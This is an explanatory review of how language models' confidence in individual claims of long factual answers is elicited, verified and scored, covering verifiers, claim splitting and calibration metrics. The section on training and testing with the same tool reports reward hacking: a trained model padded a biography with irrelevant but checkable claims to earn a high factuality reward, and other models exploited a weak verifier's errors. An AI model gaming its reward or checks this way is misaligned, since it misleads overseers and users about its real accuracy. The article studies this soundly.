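# Reasoning-based confidence calibration in long factual answers from language models

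## What it means for a model to be calibrated over a long answer

Confidence calibration in a language model is how closely the probabilities it gives its statements match how often those statements are true. The idea comes from classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list and attach a probability to it, but generated text has no such list. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different strings can express the same answer, and that the number of possible texts grows far too fast to add up the probability of all the correct ones. Long factual answers are harder still because one answer usually mixes true and false statements. Several recent methods have the model write out its reasoning before it scores what it has written. The scores often improve, but it is much less clear that the reasoning causes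 the improvement.

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist that makes ten checkable statements, such as where and when she was born and where she studied. Eight are true, but the year of her doctorate is wrong, and the prize mentioned in the last sentence went to a colleague. When a user asks for a confidence score on each statement, the model gives 0.95 for all ten.

Each of the ten statements is a claim (or "atomic claim"), a short statement of a single fact that can be checked on its own. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, give "X was born in Y" as an example. "She studied in Zürich and won a medal in 1911" would be two claims, because one half can be true while the other is false. Confidence is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a claim is true. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over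 all possible answers. A model could spread its belief over five birth years and still have a definite confidence, say 0.3, in the year it gave.

A model is calibrated if, of all the claims it scores 0.8, about 80% are true, and likewise for every other score. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) states the condition claim by claim, and in simplified notation it reads

P(claim is true | confidence = β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1.

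Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, so one biography can't show whether a model is calibrated. But if the model wrote a thousand biographies like this one, giving every claim a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of the claims were true, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Actual accuracy can be much lower than 80%. When Liu and Wang had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, write biographies, only 45.7% of its claims were correct.

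### Why one score is too few

Suppose the model now gives the whole biography a single score of 0.8. The score is right, but the reader can't tell from it that the doctorate and the prize are the claims to doubt. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with a response scored 0.7. They note that a calibrated score of 0.85 on a single claim means that a reader who accepts it should expect to be wrong about 15% of the time. A score for a whole response is an average over sentences of very different quality.

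The average can also hide poor confidence scores for individual claims. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Mistral-7B, another small open model, judged the claims in biographies it had written. Its confidence was off by an average of 24.8 percentage points when scored claim by claim, but only 8.3 points when scored biography by biography. The errors probably cancel, because too much confidence in a false claim offsets too little in a true one. Errors were larger for claims than for whole responses across the models and datasets in the study.

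Scoring every claim separately doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model could give all ten a score of 0.8. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no hint of which answers are wrong. Such a model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks true claims above false ones, whatever the absolute values of the scores. Here are four ways to score the chemist's biography, assuming the same pattern repeats over many biographies. The gap is how far each claim's score is from the share of claims with that score that are true, averaged over all ten claims.

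| Score on the eight true claims | Score on the two false claims | Average gap | Ranks true above false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Yes |

The scorer that assigns 0.80 to every claim has the smallest calibration gap, but it is useless for finding errors. The scorer with the largest gap ranks the claims perfectly. A reader would want the scorer in the last row, which has the second-smallest gap.

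In real systems, too, one of these properties can improve without the other. Abbasli and colleagues adjusted the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on trivia questions with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to held-out examples and uses it to adjust every score. The average gap fell from 0.046 to 0.013, but their measure of how well the scores pick out answers to reject stayed at 0.523 because the adjustment changed the scores without reordering them. So when a method "improves calibration", it matters which of the two properties has changed.

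### Two routes to a score

The direct route produces a confidence score without any written reasoning about the question or the claim. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the main sources of such scores. One is the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. Another is how often several sampled answers to the same question match, which works on any model but multiplies the computation required. The source that requires the least computation is verbalized confidence, where the model states a number or a phrase such as "fairly likely" along with its answer.

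In the reasoning route, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a confidence score. The score is usually verbalized here too, so the routes differ in what the model writes before it. Any language model will produce some reasoning if the prompt requests it, but much of the recent work uses reasoning models, which do so by default. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. The developers rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its working between a pair of markers, but did not reward or penalize the content of the working. During training, the working grew longer, and the model began to check its results, return to earlier steps and try other approaches. The text a reasoning model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace.

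A reasoning trace can be about the question or about the model's own certainty. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, instructed models to reason towards an answer, then to reason about how confident they should be in it, and only then to state a score. For the chemist, "her supervisor only arrived in Leipzig in 1904, so a doctorate under him in 1902 is impossible" is reasoning about the question. "The prize is a vague memory and might belong to a colleague" is reasoning about the model's own certainty. The two overlap, since a trace about the question is often full of "I think" and "maybe", but the distinction still matters. Several of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely reasoned about their confidence unless forced to, and on short trivia questions, deleting that part of one model's trace did little harm to its calibration.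 Deleting the detours and second thoughts about the question did much more harm.

The moment of scoring matters as well. Finlay and colleagues argue that a score given before reasoning and a score given after it estimate different quantities. With x for the question, z for the trace and ŷ for the answer, the two are

before: P(correct | x)

after: P(correct | x, z, ŷ).

Before a model answers a question, it can only estimate how often it gets that kind of question right, but afterwards it can estimate whether its specific answer is right. For example, if the question is when a chemist received her doctorate, the right confidence might be 0.6 before the model answers and 0.2 after it writes "1902", a year that conflicts with the rest of her biography. Both scores could be perfectly calibrated. This makes it difficult to compare confidence estimated before and after answering, because part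 of any difference comes from a change in what the model is estimating.

### What the reasoning could do to the score

A trace studied by Yoon and colleagues shows how reasoning could help a model judge its confidence. They cut the model off at successive points and collected its answer and confidence each time. The model gave the correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, every time, but its confidence changed. It rose when the model recalled that Cleisthenes had also created the council of 500, dropped when the model considered Pericles as an alternative, and recovered when the model rejected him. A model that scores its confidence directly has no step at which it could consider Pericles. If a biography credits its subject with a prize that a colleague won, the hope is that the same process would bring up the colleague.

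Reasoning can't supply a date that the model never learned, and Yoon and colleagues chose trivia questions partly because step-by-step reasoning barely improves accuracy on them. If reasoning helps with such facts, it must be by helping the model judge how reliable its memory is.

A reasoning trace may raise a model's confidence simply by reaching a conclusion. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the probability it gave the wrong answer rose steeply as the trace approached that answer, and ended higher than without reasoning. The paper calls this implicit answer conditioning: once the trace has all but stated the answer, the answer's words become easy to predict, and their probability mostly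 measures agreement with the trace. This is a serious problem for confidence scores based on word probabilities after a trace, but less of one for other kinds of score. Agreement across samples remained a useful measure of confidence with reasoning and often improved, while asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results. The study did not directly examine long text.

A model may also settle on its answer before the reasoning trace can affect it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped models at eleven evenly spaced points in their reasoning, made them answer, and counted how often the early answer matched the final one. Confidence here means this agreement, not a stated probability. Sometimes agreement rose gradually. In other cases it was high from the start, so the model had in effect settled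 on an answer and spent the rest of the trace justifying it. One commonsense question asked what a character might dislike. The trace argued that he would favour option D, which should have ruled out D but gave no support for A. The model answered A, as it had in at least 92% of the early probes. Across that benchmark, traces with high early agreement had 2.8 times as many logical flaws as those where agreement rose gradually. On the three other benchmarks the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3, so the effect is real but mostly modest.

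Two other results make it risky to treat a careful-looking reasoning trace as evidence of a careful confidence score. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that eight models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same factual question. By a standard measure of textual similarity, these pairs of traces were 96% as alike as pairs that reached the same answer. The models' expressions of confidence weakly predicted correctness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reasoning model that stated a confidence of 90 out of 100 for a wrong answer, even though a simple formula fitted to its internal activations gave well-calibrated estimates on the same kind of question. The model's reasoning hadn't carried the information in those activations into the stated number.

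### Training as a rival explanation

Comparisons between the two routes rarely isolate the effect of either one, because the models that reason well about their claims have usually also had extra training. Three methods come up often, and Lambert (2025) covers all of them at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. It uses the same next-word prediction as pretraining, except that the model learns only from the responses, not the prompts. If the examples include sensible confidence scores, the model learns to give such scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used SFT to teach Qwen3-14B to state the estimates found in its own activations, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

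GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method, so it needs a reward instead of examples to copy. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Each output's adjustment is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the reward is the share of correct claims and four biographies score 90%, 80%, 80% and 70%, their adjustments are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Often every word in a biography receives the same adjustment, including the false claims in the best one.

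DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, and needs no separate reward model. In Liu and Wang's pairs, both outputs make the same claims and differ only in the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them. Their full method, CURE, applies SFT, GRPO and DPO in turn, so comparing the finished model with the starting model can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

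## How the facts in a long answer are checked and scored

Judging whether a confidence of 0.9 was reasonable requires checking how often claims with that score are true. Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of professional annotation at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an answer of average length in its data. Most research therefore uses a verifier, a system that labels each claim supported or unsupported. The verifier is usually a language model that reads search results. Almost every calibration result for long answers depends on such labels.

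### From an answer to a list of labels

Most verifiers follow roughly the same steps:

1. The verifier splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with the chemist's name.
3. It drops statements that nobody could check, such as "her story is an inspiration".
4. It searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each remaining claim.
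5. It compares each claim with the evidence and assigns a label.
6. It combines the labels into a score for the answer.

Even the first step affects the score. Suppose the chemist's biography contains the sentence "She received her doctorate in chemistry from Leipzig in 1902", and only the year is wrong.

| Splitting rule | Claims | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the event and its details together | 1 | 0 | 0% |
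| One claim each for subject, university and year | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The same three, plus "She received a doctorate" | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Tools also differ in how they split text into claims. In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer keep an event together with the details that identify it, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is a single claim. They found that SAFE, an earlier tool, split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. Each counts separately towards the score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirmed that the choice of splitting method changes the measured accuracy of the same text. No claim size is perfect. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that very small claims lose the context that gives them meaning,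 while larger ones are no longer minimal.

A claim can receive a different label if it loses context when it is extracted from an answer. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about what would happen to the gold price if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition about demand. Human annotators judged about 13% of 451 claims that SAFE extracted from ordinary answers to be incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. Annotators also repaired incomplete claims by hand in a second set of answers, which Liu and colleagues had picked because they contained many such problems. After the repairs, 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different label, though the rate is probably lower in other answers. Many went from supported to contradicted, so careless splitting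 tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

Filtering can also miss uncheckable statements. Niwa and colleagues used a language model to revise claims to make them concrete and checkable, but all three of their annotators still judged 9.1% of the claims impossible to evaluate.

### From Wikipedia biographies to open questions

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the pipeline in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into "atomic facts", and had human annotators compare each fact with English Wikipedia. An answer's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the study showed that supported and unsupported facts can appear in the same sentence, as they did in 40% of ChatGPT's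 sentences.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people well. Neither choice works for a question about economics or car repair. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of model-written prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims with Google Search. SAFE needs a lot of computation. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run the searches and one to reach a verdict.

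Song and colleagues found that SAFE also extracted opinions, personal anecdotes and trivia such as "3.2 is a number", while its relevance check threw out some claims worth checking. Their replacement, VeriScore, extracts only claims that can be checked against a reliable source. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It then uses each claim as a search query, and a language model judges the claim against up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. The number of claims it extracts also varies sensibly with the type of text, from about two per sentence in biographies to almost none in short stories. VeriScore has since become a common choice for both testing and training models.

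For *FactBench*, Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 prompts on 150 topics from real conversations with chatbots. They picked prompts whose original answers contained many unsupported or undecidable claims, so the set is harder than everyday use. They also ran four verification tools on the same models' answers. On the hardest prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with their own tool, VERIFY, and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The scores differ partly because of how each tool splits an answer into claims, and partly because of what it does when it finds no evidence. Factcheck-GPT falls back on the language model's own knowledge, while VERIFY labels the claim undecidable. Accuracy figures from papers that used different tools therefore aren't comparable, even for the same model and prompts.

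Liu and colleagues built VeriFact on top of SAFE. VeriFact uses three language models to find incomplete claims and relations between sentences that the splitting missed, and a further step repairs them. Their benchmark, FactRBench, addresses a gap that Min and colleagues had acknowledged in FActScore, which measures accuracy but not what an answer leaves out. For each of its 1,096 prompts, FactRBench lists reference facts that a good answer might include.

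More recent tools mostly try to make checking more efficient. FaStFact skips the search for claims that its language model can already judge with high confidence. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), it also reads longer passages because search snippets often contain too little evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore by training one model to extract and judge claims together. EAVer, built by Zheng and colleagues, groups related claims and searches only when its confidence about a group is low.

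### Precision, recall and F1

A model can raise its factual precision, the share of its claims with support, simply by saying less. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with factual recall, a measure of how much supported content the answer contains. With S for the number of supported claims, N for the number of all claims, and K for the number of correct claims expected from a good answer, the formulas are

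P = S/N

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. It is 0 when S is 0.

Suppose K is 18, and a model writes an answer with 20 claims, 14 of them supported. A filter then removes the claims the model is least confident in, which include five of the six unsupported claims and three supported ones.

| Answer | Supported / all claims | P | R | F1 |
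|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 / 20 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Filtered | 11 / 12 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

This is a large gain in precision, but F1 falls slightly. A filter that removed only the six unsupported claims would have raised F1 to 0.88.

As long as S is no more than K, the formula simplifies to F1 = 2S/(N + K). Removing an unsupported claim raises the score because it lowers only N, but removing a supported claim also lowers S, which reduces the score. On average, removing a claim helps only if its chance of being supported is less than half the current F1, which here is about 0.37. A filter that cuts every claim with confidence below 0.5 would remove some claims that are worth keeping by this measure, even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

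Precision can be misleading when recall is low. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and scored the results with VeriScore. The model trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the original model. But its biographies were about three words long, and its recall was 0.019, compared with 0.472 for the original.

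F1 has its own weakness, because the score depends on the choice of K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that kind of prompt: 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher and is usually lower. In the example above, a K of 11 would give the original answer 0.82 and the filtered one 0.96, so the filter would look clearly successful. A K of 25 would give them 0.62 and 0.59, so the filter would look harmful. In real data, Amatya and colleagues found that the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as they raised K from 5 to 29. A paper that compares filtering methods by F1 should therefore state its K, and ideally try several.

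A fixed K also assumes that every question needs an answer of the same length, and any supported claim counts towards K, whether or not the claim matters. FactRBench instead measures recall as the share of reference facts that an answer covers. One of its questions is why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. Its answer had 100% precision and 34% recall.

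Reference lists can also make scores misleading. GPT-4o covered 77% of the reference facts for prompts from FactBench but only 17% for questions from Reddit. The 77% is probably inflated, because the FactBench reference facts came from the answers of four language models, including GPT-4o itself. The Reddit reference facts came from several human answers per question, and a single answer is unlikely to cover everything that several people thought worth mentioning.

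### When "unsupported" does not mean "false"

A claim labeled "unsupported" may be contradicted by the evidence, or the verifier may have found too little evidence to decide. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into the single "unsupported" category that VeriScore has reported since. In their sample, about 94% of the claims in that category were inconclusive.

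One such claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and the researchers found no evidence for or against the claim in their own longer search. Other claims failed because they summed up a whole career or a national trend, which no search snippet would state directly.

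The proportions depend on the questions. Niwa and colleagues studied 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading stories that had circulated on Japanese social media. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1% and was insufficient for 29.2%, and the other 9.1% were uncheckable. Even on topics full of false rumours, more than two thirds of the claims that a two-label verifier would label unsupported had no evidence against them. Annotators had about nine pages to read for each claim, so the searches had rarely returned nothing.

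Evidence is especially scarce for obscure subjects. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Models know less about obscure people, but Wikipedia also contains less about them, and the score can't separate the two causes. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same verifier, once against web search results and once against the person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision was 0.35 with web search and 0.14 with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and changing the source also changed the ranking of the training methods.

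The earlier *FactAlign* (2024) seems to conflict with this. It replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and reported very little effect, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions' counts of supported claims. This may be because LongFact's subjects are better documented than the people in FActScore's list, or because a correlation can stay high while every score falls by a similar amount. Either way, a model that gives 0.9 confidence to a true but poorly documented claim will look overconfident, which affects the calibration measures in the next section.

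### How often the verifiers are wrong

Min and colleagues reported the best-known error rate, "less than 2%", for the automatic version of FActScore. This is the gap between the tool's average score for a model and the human average, so it doesn't mean that the tool labels 98% of claims correctly. They found that an evaluator built on ChatGPT judged individual facts better than one built on a small LLaMA model, yet the small model's averages were often closer to the human ones. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, while the small model's errors went both ways and cancelled out. The 2% figure is therefore of little use for claim-level calibration, which needs the individual labels to be right.

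Recent audits of single claims are less reassuring. Amatya and colleagues had two of their own team label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. The two agreed on only 78% of the claims, which limits how well any verifier could have done. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, which suggests that it underestimates precision.

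Zheng and colleagues found the opposite problem when they ran several tools on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled claims, and measured how many of the unsupported claims each tool accepted. All the tools in the table except VeriFastScore and EAVer ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

| Tool | Unsupported claims it accepted | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
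| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

GPT-4.1 accepted 61% without searching, so the hundred or so searches that SAFE makes per answer did not help on this measure. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, accepted 42% without searching. These results should be read with some caution because Zheng and colleagues were promoting their own tool and could only score claims whose wording roughly matched a claim in the benchmark. VeriScore did poorly at producing such matches.

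Still, 50% is far from the result of Amatya and colleagues, who found that VeriScore accepted fewer than one in ten of the claims that both annotators considered unsupported. The difference most likely comes from the evidence. Their annotators read the kind of search results that VeriScore uses and were told to ignore anything else they knew, so if the results were misleading, the humans and the tool would make the same mistake and be counted as agreeing. The audit therefore shows that VeriScore reads its evidence fairly well, at least when it accepts a claim, but not how often that evidence leads to the wrong answer.

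Verifiers' errors also fall unevenly within an answer. A quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data directly answered the question, and the rest were mostly background. All six language models they tested as verifiers were less accurate on the direct answers than on the background claims. An overall error rate hides this, because background claims outnumber the direct answers that readers care about most.

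Human labels are also imperfect. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to check the labels in existing fact-checking benchmarks. The models flagged 344 of 1,749 examples as possibly ambiguous or wrong, and researchers then reviewed these by hand, taking about four minutes on each. *DeepFact* (2026) tested its labellers, specialists with PhD-level training, by hiding claims with known answers among those they checked. These made up a quarter of the claims, and some were real sentences with an error inserted.

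### Training and testing with the same tool

Some researchers use a verifier's labels to train models as well as test them. A model that learns its confidence from these labels learns to predict which claims the verifier will accept. This is close to predicting which claims are true when evidence is plentiful, but not when it is scarce, as with an obscure chemist. Testing the model with the same verifier can't reveal where the verifier's labels differ from the truth.

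*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses VeriScore both to reward a model during training and to evaluate it. The paper warns that the model may adapt to VeriScore's quirks, and tries to limit this risk by running VeriScore on different language models for training and testing. That helps if the quirks come from the language model, but not if they come from the rules for extracting and counting claims, which stay the same.

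Amatya and colleagues found that a model could exploit one of the scoring rules. They trained a model with the same method, whose reward depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims have support. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil and named a few famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward, although it contained nothing about Suarez. In the full version of the reward, relevance could add at most 0.1.

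The training may not have taught the model to pad its answers. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims, precision on biographies fell by 7 points for the untrained model and by only 4 for the trained one. Their training run was about a tenth as long as the original, so it shows that padding raises the reward but not what a full run would do. It raised precision on biographies by about one point, while the original paper reported a gain of 21.

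A better verifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two different verifiers and compared the verifiers' judgments with those of a panel of reference models. The weaker verifier agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. With the weaker verifier, the training reward and the panel's score clearly diverged as the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. With the stronger one, the gap was smaller, but throughout training the panel still rejected a noticeable share of the improvements the verifier newly credited.

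## How claim-level confidence is measured against the facts

After a verifier labels an answer, each claim has the model's confidence p and a label z, which is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it is unsupported. Most papers on long answers compare p and z using one or more of three formulas. Two models can rank differently under different formulas, so a conclusion about reasoning can depend on which formulas a paper reports.

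### Three measures and ten claims

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the claims into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. With N claims in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share true in b − average confidence in b|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

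Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − z_i)².

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random true claim has a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_true > p_false) + ½ · P(p_true = p_false).

Here higher is better, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven of them true. Model A gives every claim a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 0.9 to seven claims, six of which are true, and 0.6 to the other three, one of which is true.

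Model A gives all ten claims a confidence of 0.7, and seven are true, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and its AUROC is 0.5 because all the claims tie. For Model B, six of the seven claims scored 0.9 are true (86%), a gap of 0.04, and one of the three scored 0.6 is true (33%), a gap of 0.27. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.11. Model B's Brier score is 0.175. Of the 21 pairs of a true and a false claim, it ranks 12 correctly, ties 8 and ranks 1 incorrectly. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

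| Scorer | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.175 | 0.76 |
| B with every score halved | 0.30 | 0.269 | 0.76 |
| B corrected to 6/7 and 1/3 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.76 |

Like the earlier scorer that gave every claim 0.80, Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which claims are wrong. The last three rows have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A rise in AUROC is therefore evidence of better discrimination but not, on its own, of better calibration.

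In practice, a model can score well on one metric and poorly on another. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Llama-3-8B judged whether claims from biographies it had written were true. Its AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but its Brier score was 0.358, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 0.5 every time. When the same model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, its ECE was much better on LongFact (0.035) than on biographies (0.268), but its AUROC was worse.

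Measuring ECE reliably also takes many claims. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, and a bin with few claims will often show a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten claims a confidence of 0.7, often six or eight of them will be true instead of seven, and the expected ECE is about 0.11, as large as Model B's. With a thousand claims, it falls to about 0.01.

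### Is AUROC the better measure?

Liu and Wang give AUROC the most weight when evaluating CURE. They argue that ECE and the Brier score can both reward a model like A, which always predicts its average accuracy. Their argument holds for ECE, which ranks A above B, but in this example it fails for the Brier score, which ranks B higher.

The reason is that the Brier score contains both properties. If a is the overall share of true claims, and claims with the same score form a group, then

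Brier = a(1 − a) + miscalibration − separation.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's score and its share of true claims. Separation is the average squared gap between a group's share of true claims and the overall share. Model A's Brier score is 0.21 + 0 − 0 = 0.21. Model B's is lower, at 0.21 + 0.023 − 0.058 = 0.175, because its separation is greater than its miscalibration.

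Liu and Wang still have a point, for two reasons. First, a method that ranks claims well can have a worse Brier score than a constant if its absolute values are far off, as the halved version of B does. Second, the term a(1 − a) depends on how accurate the answers are. If 90% of a model's claims are true, it can score them all 0.9 and get a Brier score of 0.09, much better than Model B's, without separating true claims from false ones. Brier scores from models of different accuracy are therefore hard to compare unless the accuracy is also reported.

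AUROC does not measure calibration. In CURE's results on FactBench, the training step meant to improve calibration raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, but the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214.

AUROC can also be high for long answers when the scores don't separate true claims from false ones within any single answer, because most papers pool the claims from all the answers before ranking them. Suppose a model writes a biography of a famous person in which nine of ten claims are true, and scores them all 0.9. It then writes one of an obscure person in which three of ten are true, and scores them all 0.3. Its pooled ECE is 0 and its pooled AUROC is 0.81, which would be excellent in this field. But all the claims within each biography have the same score, so a reader can't use the scores to decide which ones to doubt.

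Amit and colleagues use "macro-AUROC" for the version that pools claims across answers and "micro-AUROC" for the version that compares only claims from the same answer. Someone reading a single answer needs micro-AUROC, but papers seldom report it.

### The same scores, per response and per claim

Averaging confidence scores over a response can hide errors in the individual scores, as it did for Mistral-7B's biographies in the earlier example. *Atomic Calibration* tested this by computing ECE at both the claim level and the response level from the same scores and labels. The response-level figure compares the average confidence in a response with the share of its claims that were true. The table uses agreement scores, which measure the share of 20 other sampled answers that supported each claim.

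| Model | Biographies: per claim | Biographies: per response | LongFact: per claim | LongFact: per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.020 |

On LongFact, Qwen2-7B's error was more than 6 percentage points when measured per claim but 2 when measured per response, which looks close to ideal. The error was larger per claim in 41 of 45 comparisons across three models, five scoring methods and three datasets. In the other four, the difference was less than one point.

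The errors can cancel completely. For example, a response with one true claim given a confidence of 0.3 and one false claim given a confidence of 0.7 has a response-level error of zero.

ECE is fairer than the Brier score for comparing claim-level and response-level calibration here. For Llama-3-8B on biographies, the study's Brier scores are 0.178 per claim and 0.033 per response, a much bigger difference than in ECE, but much of it comes from how the score is calculated. A claim is either true or false, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8 gives an average Brier score of 0.16, whereas a response that is 80% true and has a confidence of 0.8 gets a Brier score of 0.

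### When a statement is partly true

Some methods score sentences instead of claims, and a sentence can be partly right, like the one that gives the wrong year for the Leipzig doctorate. The simplest solution is to let the label z be any number from 0 to 1 and keep the formulas for ECE and the Brier score as they are.

A confidence score of 0.7 is ambiguous when an answer can be partly correct. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that it could mean a 70% chance that the text is completely correct, or certainty that the text is 70% correct. They replace the single score with a distribution over levels of correctness, such as ratings from 0 to 5. The model might assign a probability of 10% to a rating of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5. They also treat correctness as a distribution, because two people may reasonably rate the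 same long answer differently.

Their version of ECE, called ECE-M, treats each level s as its own yes-or-no question: is this answer exactly s correct? It computes the ECE of the model's probabilities for that question, then averages over the levels according to how common they are:

ECE-M = Σ_s P(correctness = s) · ECE_s.

ECE-M can mislead in much the same way as ECE. One baseline in the study used the probability of the whole text, which is tiny for a long answer, so all its confidence fell on the lowest rating. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this baseline had an ECE-M of 0.282. Having the model rate its own answer several times gave a slightly worse 0.290, even though the baseline's confidence had almost no correlation with correctness (0.007, compared with 0.163 for the self-ratings).

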